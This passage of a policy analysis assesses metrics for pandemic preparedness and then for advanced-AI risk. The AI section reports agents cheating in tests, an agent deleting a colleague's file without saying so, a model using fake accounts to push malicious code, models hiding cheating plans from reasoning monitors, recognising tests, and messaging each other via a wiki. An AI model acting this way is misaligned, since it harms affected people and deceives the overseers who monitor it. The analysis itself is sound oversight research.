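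The GHS Index's scores on individual topics are more useful than its overall score. On the revised questions, the UK scored 0 in 2019 for exercising its response plans and 0 for case-based investigation, which includes contact tracing. A minister would have found those two zeros hard to explain away, even with the UK near the top of the overall ranking. But a high score may show only that a country has written plans. The UK scored 100 on antimicrobial resistance, and the index justifies its answers there by citing documents such as a five-year national plan and a 20-year vision.

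### Whether high scores meant fewer Covid-19 deaths

The index did poorly in its first tests. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) studied the mostly rich members of the OECD in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*. Other researchers found that countries with higher scores had more deaths per person. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, observed that most published tests of the index had concluded that it failed.

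The results also depended partly on timing. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, tracked the correlation between scores and death rates in the larger EU countries and the UK during the pandemic. Early on, the correlation was 0.52 (on a scale from −1 to 1), meaning that countries rated as better prepared tended to have higher death rates. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55. The sample was small, but the same scores for the same countries supported opposite conclusions within about a year.

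The early comparisons also had two biases. Countries with good laboratories and death records count more of their Covid-19 deaths, and countries with high scores tend to have older populations, whom the virus was much more likely to kill. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both in 183 countries. They took each country's excess deaths (deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times) and divided them by the deaths it would have had if each of its age groups had died of Covid-19 at the American rate.

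Suppose that calculation gives 100,000 expected deaths and the country had 150,000, so its ratio is 1.5. Ledesma and colleagues found that, after allowing for national income, scoring five points higher on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. With five more points, the country's ratio would be 1.29, or 21,000 fewer deaths.

That is a large effect, but it depends on who estimated the deaths.

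| Source of the estimates of excess deaths | Change in the ratio for five extra points |
|---|---|
| Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre | −0.21 |
| WHO | +0.07 |
| *The Economist* | +0.01 |

The last two results are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Many countries with low scores have no reliable death records, so all three groups had to estimate deaths there with models. For those countries, the American centre's estimates are generally two to three times WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues prefer the higher figures because the other two sets seem to rely more on official counts, which are far too low in places with little testing. They may well be right, but the main result still depends on the countries whose death tolls are least certain.

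The link is also weaker than the paper suggests. Because the researchers tested 57 measures, they set a limit of 0.0009 on the p-value, the chance of seeing a link at least that strong if none existed. After allowing for income, the p-value for the overall score was 0.0015, above that limit. Of the six categories, only risk environment met it. Three of the eight authors worked at NTI, which publishes the index.

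Islands obscure part of the relationship between scores and deaths. They had low scores on average but far fewer excess deaths, about 59 per 100,000 people compared with 155 elsewhere, probably because many of them could close their borders. When researchers analysed 145 non-island jurisdictions separately, the index predicted excess deaths much better. For a place with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score ten points higher predicted about 27 fewer, after allowing for income and corruption. Among 49 islands, the score did not predict excess deaths. The analysis counts the UK as an island, although it did not close its borders as New Zealand did. The main weakness is that the death estimates again come from a modelling project led by the American centre, so the result could also shrink if WHO's figures were used. The final version found no robust evidence that high scorers also had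 better economic growth, although an early draft had reported this.

The latest study, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), uses recorded deaths instead of modelled ones. It covers only the 59 countries with index scores and complete monthly death records, and compares deaths in 2020 to 2024 with each country's earlier trend. Countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link was no longer significant in most years once the study separated advanced economies from emerging ones. Its 2021 model based on category scores estimated excess deaths at about 12% of normal mortality in advanced economies and 28% in emerging ones.

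This suggests that the index mostly measures whether a country is rich and well run. The study can't rule out a real effect of preparedness, because dividing 59 countries into two groups leaves small samples, and the 59 are richer than the world as a whole. An adviser to the British government mainly needs to compare the UK with similar countries or with its own past, and the evidence is weakest for those comparisons. The United States had the highest score in 2021, yet 40 of the 57 high-income countries in Ledesma and colleagues' analysis had a lower death ratio.

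The risk environment category has the best record in these studies. It was the only category in which higher scores still predicted fewer deaths when Ledesma and colleagues switched to the other two sets of estimates. But it measures things such as government effectiveness, inequality and infrastructure, which a health minister can do little to change within one parliamentary term.

### Is prediction the right test?

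Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, argue that critics are wrong to expect the scores to predict outcomes, because they should be used to find gaps that a country needs to fill. A country can have excellent laboratories and still do badly if its leaders ignore the results or the public doesn't trust them, and other countries can hardly hold it to account for having poor leaders. They also think total deaths are too crude a measure of success, since a country may do well before vaccines arrive and badly afterwards, or save lives but do great harm to its schools.

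Rose and colleagues make a similar case by comparing the index to a fire alarm inspection. An inspector can check that the alarms work without knowing whether people will leave the building when they hear one.

That is a good defence of the individual items but a poor one of the total. Many fires have shown that alarms save lives, but the evidence for many items on the index is much weaker. Rose and colleagues found that some items were associated with more deaths, including the one that rewards open borders. Stoto and colleagues call the capacities necessary but not sufficient for a good outcome, yet several islands had good outcomes with low scores. An adviser can still tell a minister that the country has no system for tracing thousands of contacts, but should not say that a rise in its score from 67 to 70 has made the country safer.

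Stoto and colleagues quote an independent panel, set up after Covid-19, that wanted measurement to reflect how systems operate under "real-world stress". Performance targets are an attempt to measure this.

### Seven days, one day, seven days

The 7-1-7 target gives a country seven days from the start of an outbreak to detect it, one day to notify the public health authorities, and another seven days to complete the first steps of a response, such as sending investigators and confirming the disease in a laboratory. Resolve to Save Lives, a health organisation that promotes the target, reports successful pilots in six countries. WHO's Africa office has adopted the target, and the Pandemic Fund, which finances preparedness in poorer countries, includes it in its results framework.

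Suppose the first patient in an outbreak falls ill on 1 March. A doctor notices the cluster on 10 March and reports it on 11 March, and the first response steps are complete on 17 March. Detection took nine days, notification one and the response six. The country missed the seven-day detection target by two days, so officials know they need to help doctors recognise the disease sooner.

Aaron Bochner and colleagues applied the target to 41 outbreaks and other health threats in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022.

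| Deadline | Events that met it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Detection within 7 days | 22 | 54% |
| Notification within 1 day | 29 | 71% |
| First steps within 7 days | 20 | 49% |
| All three | 11 | 27% |

Officials worked out the dates afterwards from their records, so some will be wrong. But the events were real, and 41 of them give far more information than one pandemic does.

The target does well on most of the five tests of an anchor. The UK has outbreaks of measles, meningitis and food poisoning every year, so performance could be measured often, and missing a deadline would count as failure. Ministers can shorten the delays by paying for laboratories, local health teams and better reporting systems. They have less control over detection when a disease has vague early symptoms or spreads for weeks before anyone looks ill.

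The biggest flaw in detection time as a measure is that officials can calculate it only for the outbreaks they find. A country that improves its surveillance may discover old outbreaks it would previously have missed, and these will raise its average detection time. A country with no surveillance would have no detection times to report.

### The 100 Days Mission

Leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, welcomed a more ambitious target at their 2021 summit in Cornwall. The UK government's *100 Days Mission First Implementation Report* describes the aim as having tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of detecting a pandemic threat. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, says Covid-19 vaccines took 326 days. According to modelling cited in CEPI's *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026), meeting the target would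 have saved eight million lives and $13 trillion.

The UK approved its first Covid-19 vaccine on 2 December 2020, but how long that took depends on when the threat is considered to have become known, so response times are partly a matter of judgement.

| Possible start of the clock | Days to first approval |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019: WHO learns of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan | 337 |
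| 11 January 2020: scientists publish the virus's genome | 326 |
| 30 January 2020: WHO declares an international emergency | 307 |

A 30-day difference would matter a great deal for a 100-day target. The end point is open to argument too, because approving a vaccine is much easier than making and delivering billions of doses. If approval is enough, a government could meet the deadline with only a few thousand doses in a warehouse.

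The mission can also be properly tested only when a new threat appears. Between threats, its secretariat, the IPPS, publishes progress reports. The *100 Days Mission Annual Report* (2024) contains a scorecard and covers research on vaccines, treatments and tests separately. The report can show where research is lacking, but it measures preparation, and a promising project may still fail against an unfamiliar virus. The UK's latest pandemic strategy notes that there is still no vaccine for HIV, more than 40 years after scientists identified it.

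Practice runs could provide more frequent measurements. CEPI plans to stress-test its networks of laboratories and manufacturers over the next five years. The British government could join in and time the parts it controls, such as how fast its regulator reviews a trial or how soon hospitals can enrol patients. The government can't promise that a vaccine will work, and it may depend on foreign companies and export rules for manufacturing.

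### What national exercises measure

In October 2016 the UK government held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a severe flu pandemic. The exercise showed that the country's plans could not cope, particularly in social care. Officials did not publish the report until October 2020, after a newspaper printed a leaked copy. The Covid-19 Inquiry later heard that the government had completed only 8 of the report's 22 recommendations by June 2020. Few people outside government knew about the weaknesses, so ministers faced no consequences for leaving them unfixed.

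The government held a much bigger exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025, with thousands of participants across all four nations of the UK. The scenario was a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Most enteroviruses cause mild illness, but some can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Participants worked through the virus's emergence, containment and mitigation on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, according to a ministerial statement (Parallel Parliament, 2025). A minister told the Lords in January 2026 that a fourth phase, on recovery, would follow that summer (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

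The health department's new *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (DHSC, 2026) uses some early findings from Pegasus. It says the exercise showed how important it is for the four governments to work together. Officials also used Pegasus to test a draft plan for respiratory pandemics, which they are now adapting to diseases that spread by other routes, such as touch or mosquitoes. The department wants to consult a wider range of scientific advisers next time. These conclusions are sensible, but an outsider cannot use them to judge how well the country performed.

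The full report on the exercise is due in winter 2026, according to the web page for the UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026). In its *Inquiry Recommendations*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry calls for a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six. Counting from the exercise's last day in October 2025, the report should have appeared by the end of January 2026. Ministers could fairly reply that the exercise did not end until the recovery phase, but by that reasoning a government can delay publication by adding another phase.

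The Scottish Government notes that the Inquiry wants a UK-wide exercise at least every three years, covering everything from the first outbreak to several waves. Testing preparedness every three years is much better than testing it only when a pandemic happens. But an exercise measures preparedness only if somebody sets a standard beforehand and records the result. Organisers could time how long participants took to agree on closing a port, or count how many care homes received the right guidance within a day. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reports that seventeen local emergency forums complained of inconsistent guidance and stretched resources after Solaris, a smaller exercise held to prepare for Pegasus. If Pegasus recorded the same problems in a comparable way, officials could tell whether guidance and resources had improved.

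Holding exercises does not by itself seem to predict fewer deaths in the Covid-19 pandemic. Ledesma and colleagues found no significant link between deaths and a country's score for exercising its plans. Rose and colleagues found that a higher score went with slightly more deaths in the first 100 days. The exercises are very unlikely to have caused those extra deaths, and the countries that hold them may simply have been better connected, so that the virus arrived sooner. The index also gives credit for running and reviewing an exercise, regardless of how the participants performed. In the US, speakers at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Public Health Emergency Planning* called the early response to Covid-19 suboptimal, despite years of plans, exercises and smaller outbreaks.

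An exercise also leaves out some of the pressures that cause bad decisions. A minister who closes schools in an exercise faces no angry parents and loses no tax revenue. Officials know when the exercise will end, whereas in March 2020 nobody knew whether the restrictions would last weeks or years.

### From small outbreaks to the worst cases

The case for using small outbreaks as a guide is that a pandemic's first days look much like those of any other outbreak. A doctor has to notice something strange, a laboratory has to identify it, and someone has to find the patient's contacts. Experience also seems to help. Rose and colleagues found that countries that had dealt with SARS or MERS, two earlier coronaviruses, had fewer excess deaths for roughly the first 300 days of Covid-19, though the advantage had largely faded by day 500.

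A response system can work very well until it runs out of staff. In February 2020 Public Health England told the government's scientific advisers that it could cope with five new Covid-19 cases a week, which would mean isolating about 800 contacts. Modelling suggested it might manage 50. If cases start at five a week and double every four days, they pass 50 a week in about 13 days. England could have met all three 7-1-7 deadlines for its first few patients and still lost control of the outbreak the same month. The UK stopped routine community testing on 12 March.

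Severe pandemics also require decisions that small outbreaks don't, such as whether the prime minister should close schools or the chancellor should pay millions of people to stay at home. In the government's reasonable worst case for a respiratory pandemic, half the population falls ill, 1.34 million people are in hospital and 840,000 die, about four times the UK's death toll from Covid-19. A local outbreak can't show how hospitals would manage that many patients.

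A deliberate release could be harder still. An attacker could infect people in several cities at once and choose a disease that existing drugs do not treat. On 18 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax in the United States. Doctors confirmed the first case 16 days later, on 4 October, after several people had developed skin infections that their doctors had not recognised. The delay would have mattered far more with a contagious disease, because anthrax rarely spreads between people.

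A country's speed in small outbreaks is better evidence of weakness than of readiness for a pandemic. A country that takes three weeks to notice a cluster of meningitis will probably be slow to notice an engineered virus, but one that takes three days may still be unable to test a million people. An adviser would need to measure speed in small outbreaks and test separately whether the system can expand to handle a large one.

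### A possible set of yearly targets

The health department's strategy lists 15 outcomes to work towards by 2030. One is the "rapid scale-up of diagnostic tests", and another is that appropriate protective equipment supports the response. The outcomes don't specify how fast or how much. In *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* (2026), the UK government promised services for large-scale testing and contact tracing, and bigger stocks of testing supplies. These promises could be made measurable without much change to the policy.

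Britain tried a numerical pandemic target in 2020. On 2 April Matt Hancock, then health secretary, promised 100,000 Covid-19 tests a day by the end of the month. On 1 May he announced that the government had carried out 122,347 the day before. But the total included about 40,000 kits that had been posted to homes or sent to other sites, and nobody knew how many would be used. Without those, the figure was about 82,000. The government badly needed good news and gamed the target. Still, the target probably helped to raise testing several-fold that month, which vague encouragement might not have done.

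The levels in the following sketch are only examples. An adviser could report on each target every year.

| Target | Example of a level | Likely gaming | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreaks that meet all three 7-1-7 deadlines | 85% | Choosing a late start date, or leaving out outbreaks found late | Outside scientists choose a sample and set the dates |
| Surge drill for testing and tracing | One region returns 5,000 results a day within two weeks | Counting kits sent out, or keeping extra staff on standby | The adviser picks the region and date in secret, and counts only results that reach patients |
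| Delivery of protective equipment | 95% of chosen hospitals and care homes receive usable stock within three days | Favouring places near the warehouse, or sending out-of-date masks | Random selection, and inspectors who open the boxes |
| Laboratory sprint | A working test for an unfamiliar virus within 14 days of receiving its genetic sequence | Choosing a virus very similar to a known one | Outside scientists choose the virus |
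| Screening of DNA orders | Suppliers stop 95% of suspicious test orders | Warning suppliers, or making the orders easy to spot | Independent testers design and place the orders |
| Lessons from exercises | 90% fixed and retested within a year | Recording only easy lessons, or closing them on paper | The adviser writes the list and watches the retest |

The DNA target is the only one aimed at preventing a pandemic rather than responding to it. Companies sell made-to-order DNA, which someone could misuse to build a dangerous virus, and British guidance on checking orders and customers is voluntary. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 flu virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. A government could improve that result quickly by making screening compulsory, but this would have less effect on foreign suppliers or on people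 with their own DNA-making machines.

These numbers would show progress much sooner than a count of pandemics. Detecting a halving of a 1-in-100 yearly risk by counting disasters would take about 2,000 years. Suppose instead that 70% of outbreaks meet the 7-1-7 deadlines one year and 85% the next. With about 120 outbreaks in each year, an adviser would have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size by the usual statistical standard. With only 20 outbreaks a year, though, a 15-point change could easily be due to chance, so the adviser should publish the number of outbreaks alongside the percentage.

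Drills cost money and take staff away from patients, so ministers can reasonably argue for holding fewer of them. A hospital that is full in January should not have to stage a mock pandemic. The adviser could test a few places at random each year, as food inspectors do, and accept less precise results.

It should also not average the six results into one score. A single number would be easier to put in a headline, but a very good laboratory could then offset an empty warehouse.

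## Advanced AI: compute, capability and risk thresholds

AI companies and outside testers publish new measurements whenever a leading model is released, so an adviser on AI would rarely lack data. But there is no agreed level at which any of these measurements would show that a government had failed, and a model with good scores may still be dangerous. The catastrophes that worry people most are an attacker using a model to help make a biological weapon, and a model acting against its developer's wishes in ways nobody can stop.

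Six kinds of number could serve as an anchor.

| Candidate | What it measures | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How much calculation went into building a model | The developer |
| Capability threshold | Whether a model can do something specific and dangerous | Mostly the developer, sometimes with outside testers |
| Time horizon | How long a task the model can complete | METR, a research nonprofit |
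| Misbehaviour rate | How often a model cheats or breaks rules in tests | Developers, government institutes and testing firms |
| Incident count | How often something has gone wrong | Developers, testers and users |
| Risk limit | The highest acceptable probability of a catastrophe | In principle, a developer or regulator |

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if that number exceeds 10²⁵. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks and take on extra safety duties.

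As a rule of thumb, compute is about 6 × the model's parameters × the tokens in its training data. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are short pieces of text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold. With half as many parameters, it would need about 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations and stay below the threshold.

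A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, without anyone having to judge how dangerous the model is. But developers keep getting more ability out of each operation. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that better methods had been halving the compute needed for a given standard of language ability about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations one year would take an eighth of that two years later. Developers can also make a small model more capable by training it on a large one's answers, or get more ability from a model by letting it do more calculation each time someone uses it.

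The Commission can change the threshold or add a smaller model to the list, and a developer can argue that its large model poses no systemic risk. So the threshold mainly determines which companies have to answer questions, and a company crossing it does not mean that a minister has failed. A government could cap total compute, but the cap would be a poor equivalent of a carbon budget for emissions, because one model could do more damage than all the others put together.

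### Capability thresholds

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company will add if a model acquires them. A typical capability threshold is the ability to give serious help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that established risk management starts from a tolerable level of risk, while AI developers mostly use these thresholds instead.

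Many developers also judge a model by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds to some baseline, but their baselines differ. One company might compare its model with what a person could do without AI, and another with models already on the market. The second method can hide a steady increase in risk. If each new model adds 10% to the risk from the one before, each looks acceptable, but after ten models the risk is 2.6 times as high.

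It is also hard to prove that a model lacks a capability. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The tasks were not hard enough to put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still concluded, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

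Developers can rewrite their thresholds, as chancellors rewrite fiscal rules. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to two of the company's thresholds, one for AI that automates AI research and one for biological and chemical weapons. Revising thresholds can be sensible, because the first versions were guesses about systems that did not yet exist. But *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that the company's latest policy abandons its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance of safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility.

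Even an unchanged threshold can be hard to apply. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The reviewers had seen a private version of the report and a lot of other unpublished data. The Climate Change Committee, by contrast, can say definitely whether the UK has exceeded a carbon budget.

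### Time horizons

The time horizon is the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

1. People with relevant skills do a set of tasks, and researchers time them.
2. A model attempts the same tasks.
3. Researchers fit a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as the human time gets longer.
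4. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve reaches 50%.

Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of tasks that take a person ten minutes, 50% of those that take two hours and 10% of those that take a day. Its time horizon is two hours, even if it finishes the two-hour tasks in five minutes.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon of the best public models had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, though on a new and harder set of tasks. At that rate, time horizons would grow tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two. The Climate Change Committee reports on adaptation every two years, and an adviser on AI would need to report far more often.

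The exact horizons are uncertain. One earlier model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is about four months of progress, so for many purposes the error matters less than it seems.

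The bigger problem is that models are becoming too capable for the tasks to measure. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars. On the current trend, model horizons would grow from 27 hours to 32 in less than a month.

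Tasks that a computer can mark may also be a poor guide to work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (the y is the vertical axis of a graph), an essay on benchmarks, argues that scores can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another, because a small difference in score may be a huge difference in practice.

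A time horizon measures ability rather than danger, which is its main drawback for an adviser. The same skill could help a model find a drug or break into a hospital's computers, and a government that wants economic growth will welcome a longer time horizon. The measure is more useful for setting deadlines. If ministers say a new testing regime will take two years to build, an adviser can reply that by then models may be able to complete tasks a hundred times as long.

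### Rates of cheating in tests

A model's behaviour is closer to what people fear than its ability is. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, sometimes cheat by fooling the scoring system or breaking rules instead of doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without telling anyone.

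In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publicly compares how often 20 models cheat across 25 scenarios. The rates below come from the tracker, except the last, which Faisal reports.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
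| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These numbers do well on several of the five tests of an anchor. They are measured often, anyone can understand them, and they vary enough to suggest that developers can change them a great deal, with an almost eightfold difference even among Google's own models. But small differences, such as that between 0.8% and 1.1%, could easily be luck, because Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times and the total may not be much more than 125 runs per model.

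A low rate of cheating can still mean many cases. If an agent cheated on 0.8% of real tasks, it would cheat on 8,000 of every million. A company that halved this rate while its agents did ten times as much work would have five times as many cases. An adviser would therefore want to know how much people use each model, but companies rarely publish that in detail.

Testers also count only the cheating they catch. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses another AI model to review what an agent did, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the American standards agency, similarly warns that its figures show what its tool detected rather than how any model truly behaves. If a laboratory switched to a better monitor, its measured rate of cheating could rise even though its models stayed the same.

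Nobody knows how well an AI model's cheating on everyday tasks predicts a catastrophe. An agent that deletes someone else's file to finish a job is ignoring limits, so it is reasonable to worry about what it would do with access to a power grid. But a model that never cheated on small tasks could still fail badly in a situation the testers had not thought of, just as small outbreaks can be a poor guide to pandemics.

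### Models that recognise tests

AI models can sometimes recognise a test, and one that does may behave well only while it thinks someone is checking. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker. That rate may accurately reflect how the model behaves when it isn't being tested, but outsiders can't be sure from the tests alone.

AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The improvement could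 have come from better training or from the models recognising that they were being tested, so an adviser who saw only the falling rate would probably report progress that might not be real.

Training a model against a measure can also make the measure less reliable. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which lets monitors look for signs of bad intentions. In an experiment at OpenAI, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, 2025) penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The model learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating. Counting only the written plans would have shown a large improvement, but much of it came from the model no longer writing its plans down.

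A developer can game a safety test without intending to, because training rewards whatever gets a good score. British ministers cannot game a target this way. When Matt Hancock's department counted testing kits it had only posted, people chose to do so, and journalists could ask them about it. The OpenAI researchers recommended against putting strong training pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning. A regulator that set a legal limit on cheating that models openly discuss in their reasoning would push developers to apply that pressure.

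### Counting incidents

Incidents are real events, so counting them avoids some of the doubts about artificial tests, but the count depends heavily on how hard someone looks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test records and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search had missed some records, and a fourth case turned up in August while staff were gathering material for METR. The company then widened the search to 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for closer review, which found no other cases as serious.

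The number of reported incidents rose from three to four because Anthropic looked harder, and a company that never looked would have reported none. An adviser who ranked companies by this number would reward the careless ones. A better measure would combine the count with the number of records searched and an outside check on the search.

The four cases also show how hard it is to decide what an incident measures. In each, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the real internet. The same outside company had built all four tests, so they could be counted as four failures by a model or as one contractor's mistake. According to Calvin's list of complaints, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming the faulty set-up rather than the model's goals, and later backed away from that position.

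Outsiders may also learn of incidents late. Moody (2026) writes that OpenAI seems to have known for many months that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and were using it to exchange messages. Public reports can fill some of the gaps. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 user complaints about AI agents, of which an automated classifier rated 121 as severe. The site describes the complaints as reports rather than verified events. The total will grow as more people use agents, even if the agents get no worse.

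### A risk limit, from the world to one developer

A risk limit would address the danger directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) found that AI companies did not seem to set limits on the likelihood and severity of harm, although regulators in other industries do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested that an acceptable chance of AI causing human extinction would be 1 in 100 million a year. Turning that into a figure for one developer takes only a few steps.

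1. The world has about 8.3 billion people, so a yearly chance of 1 in 100 million amounts to 83 expected deaths a year. That is the tolerable harm, counting only people alive today.
2. Suppose ten developers are capable of causing the catastrophe. If they share the limit equally, each gets 1 in 1 billion a year.
3. If a developer releases four major models a year, each model gets 1 in 4 billion.

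By the rule for rare events, a developer would need about 3 billion years without a catastrophe to confirm that it was within its risk limit. The risk would therefore have to be estimated with a model, as it is for nuclear reactors, but without the decades of data that exist for reactor parts.

The answer also depends on which risk limit one starts from. British nuclear inspectors stop asking for improvements once a person's yearly risk of death from accidents at a site is below about 1 in 1 million. Extinction would kill everyone, so the same figure applied to AI would allow each of the ten developers a risk of 1 in 10 million, which is a hundred times laxer. The choice of starting limit depends on whether killing everyone at once is worse than the same number of separate deaths. Most people who work on extinction think it is far worse, because there would be no future generations.

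Dividing the risk limit among developers is also a political problem. Equal shares would allow a careful company no more risk than a careless one, and each new developer would shrink everyone else's share. If a company in another country ignored the limit, the others could not make up for it by being safer, since one developer's risk could exceed the limit for the whole world.

Because such probabilities are very hard to estimate, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that companies use a risk limit to help set their capability thresholds and then base most decisions on those thresholds. The following example uses invented figures for a smaller catastrophe.

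Suppose society will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that one developer's models enable a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Suppose also that five groups a year attempt an attack, and one of them tries to use this developer's model. If safeguards stop nine in ten attempts to use the model, a group gets real help once every ten years on average. The risk then stays within the limit only if that help raises the group's chance of success by no more than 1 in 1,000.

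In principle, the developer could now test whether it meets the limit by having volunteers attempt harmless versions of the laboratory work. But even if every volunteer failed, it would take about 3,000 of them to rule out a success rate above 1 in 1,000. Better safeguards make the limit easier to meet and to check. If they stopped 99% of attempts, the permitted increase would be 1 in 100 and about 300 volunteers would be enough.

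Attackers can also try more than once. Gray Swan found that a single attempt to get past GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards worked 2.9% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 24. They probably aren't independent, and a company can ban a suspicious user long before the 24th. An attacker who got an answer would also still have much to do before having a weapon. Even so, the 90% in the example could be much too optimistic.

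The number of groups is the weakest figure in the calculation, because nobody can observe most of them. If there were 50 a year instead of five, the permitted increase would fall to 1 in 10,000. A developer that wanted to release a model could choose the lower number of groups. The calculation is still worth doing because the developer has to state its assumptions, and an intelligence agency might have a better estimate of the number of groups than the developer does.

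### Safety cases and METR's review

Anthropic's August 2026 report is a kind of safety case, the documented argument for safety that British nuclear operators must produce. Its section on misalignment, meaning a model behaving in ways its developer did not intend, rests on eight main claims. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and that harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It also lists ways it could be wrong, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

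A reader can't multiply these phrases as a nuclear engineer multiplies failure rates. If "very unlikely" means a 5% chance that the misalignment exists, and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the safeguards would contain it, there is a 2% chance of misalignment that the safeguards would not contain. If the phrases mean 1% and 80%, that chance is 0.2%. These percentages are invented and leave out the other claims, but both pairs are consistent with the same wording, and the resulting risks differ tenfold.

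Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, not because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples in the private version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

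METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut parts of it but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to the company's comments. A statutory adviser should not have to accept such terms, because readers can't know about reviews that a company blocks.

### Can a verdict replace a shortfall?

In some ways METR's verdict is more useful than a number. A shortfall of 101 Mt shows that the UK's climate plans are inadequate, but not which ones fall short. METR's criticisms point to weaknesses that Anthropic could fix, such as its monitoring. The European Systemic Risk Board has also shown that assessors can grade an explanation without any measure of the overall risk.

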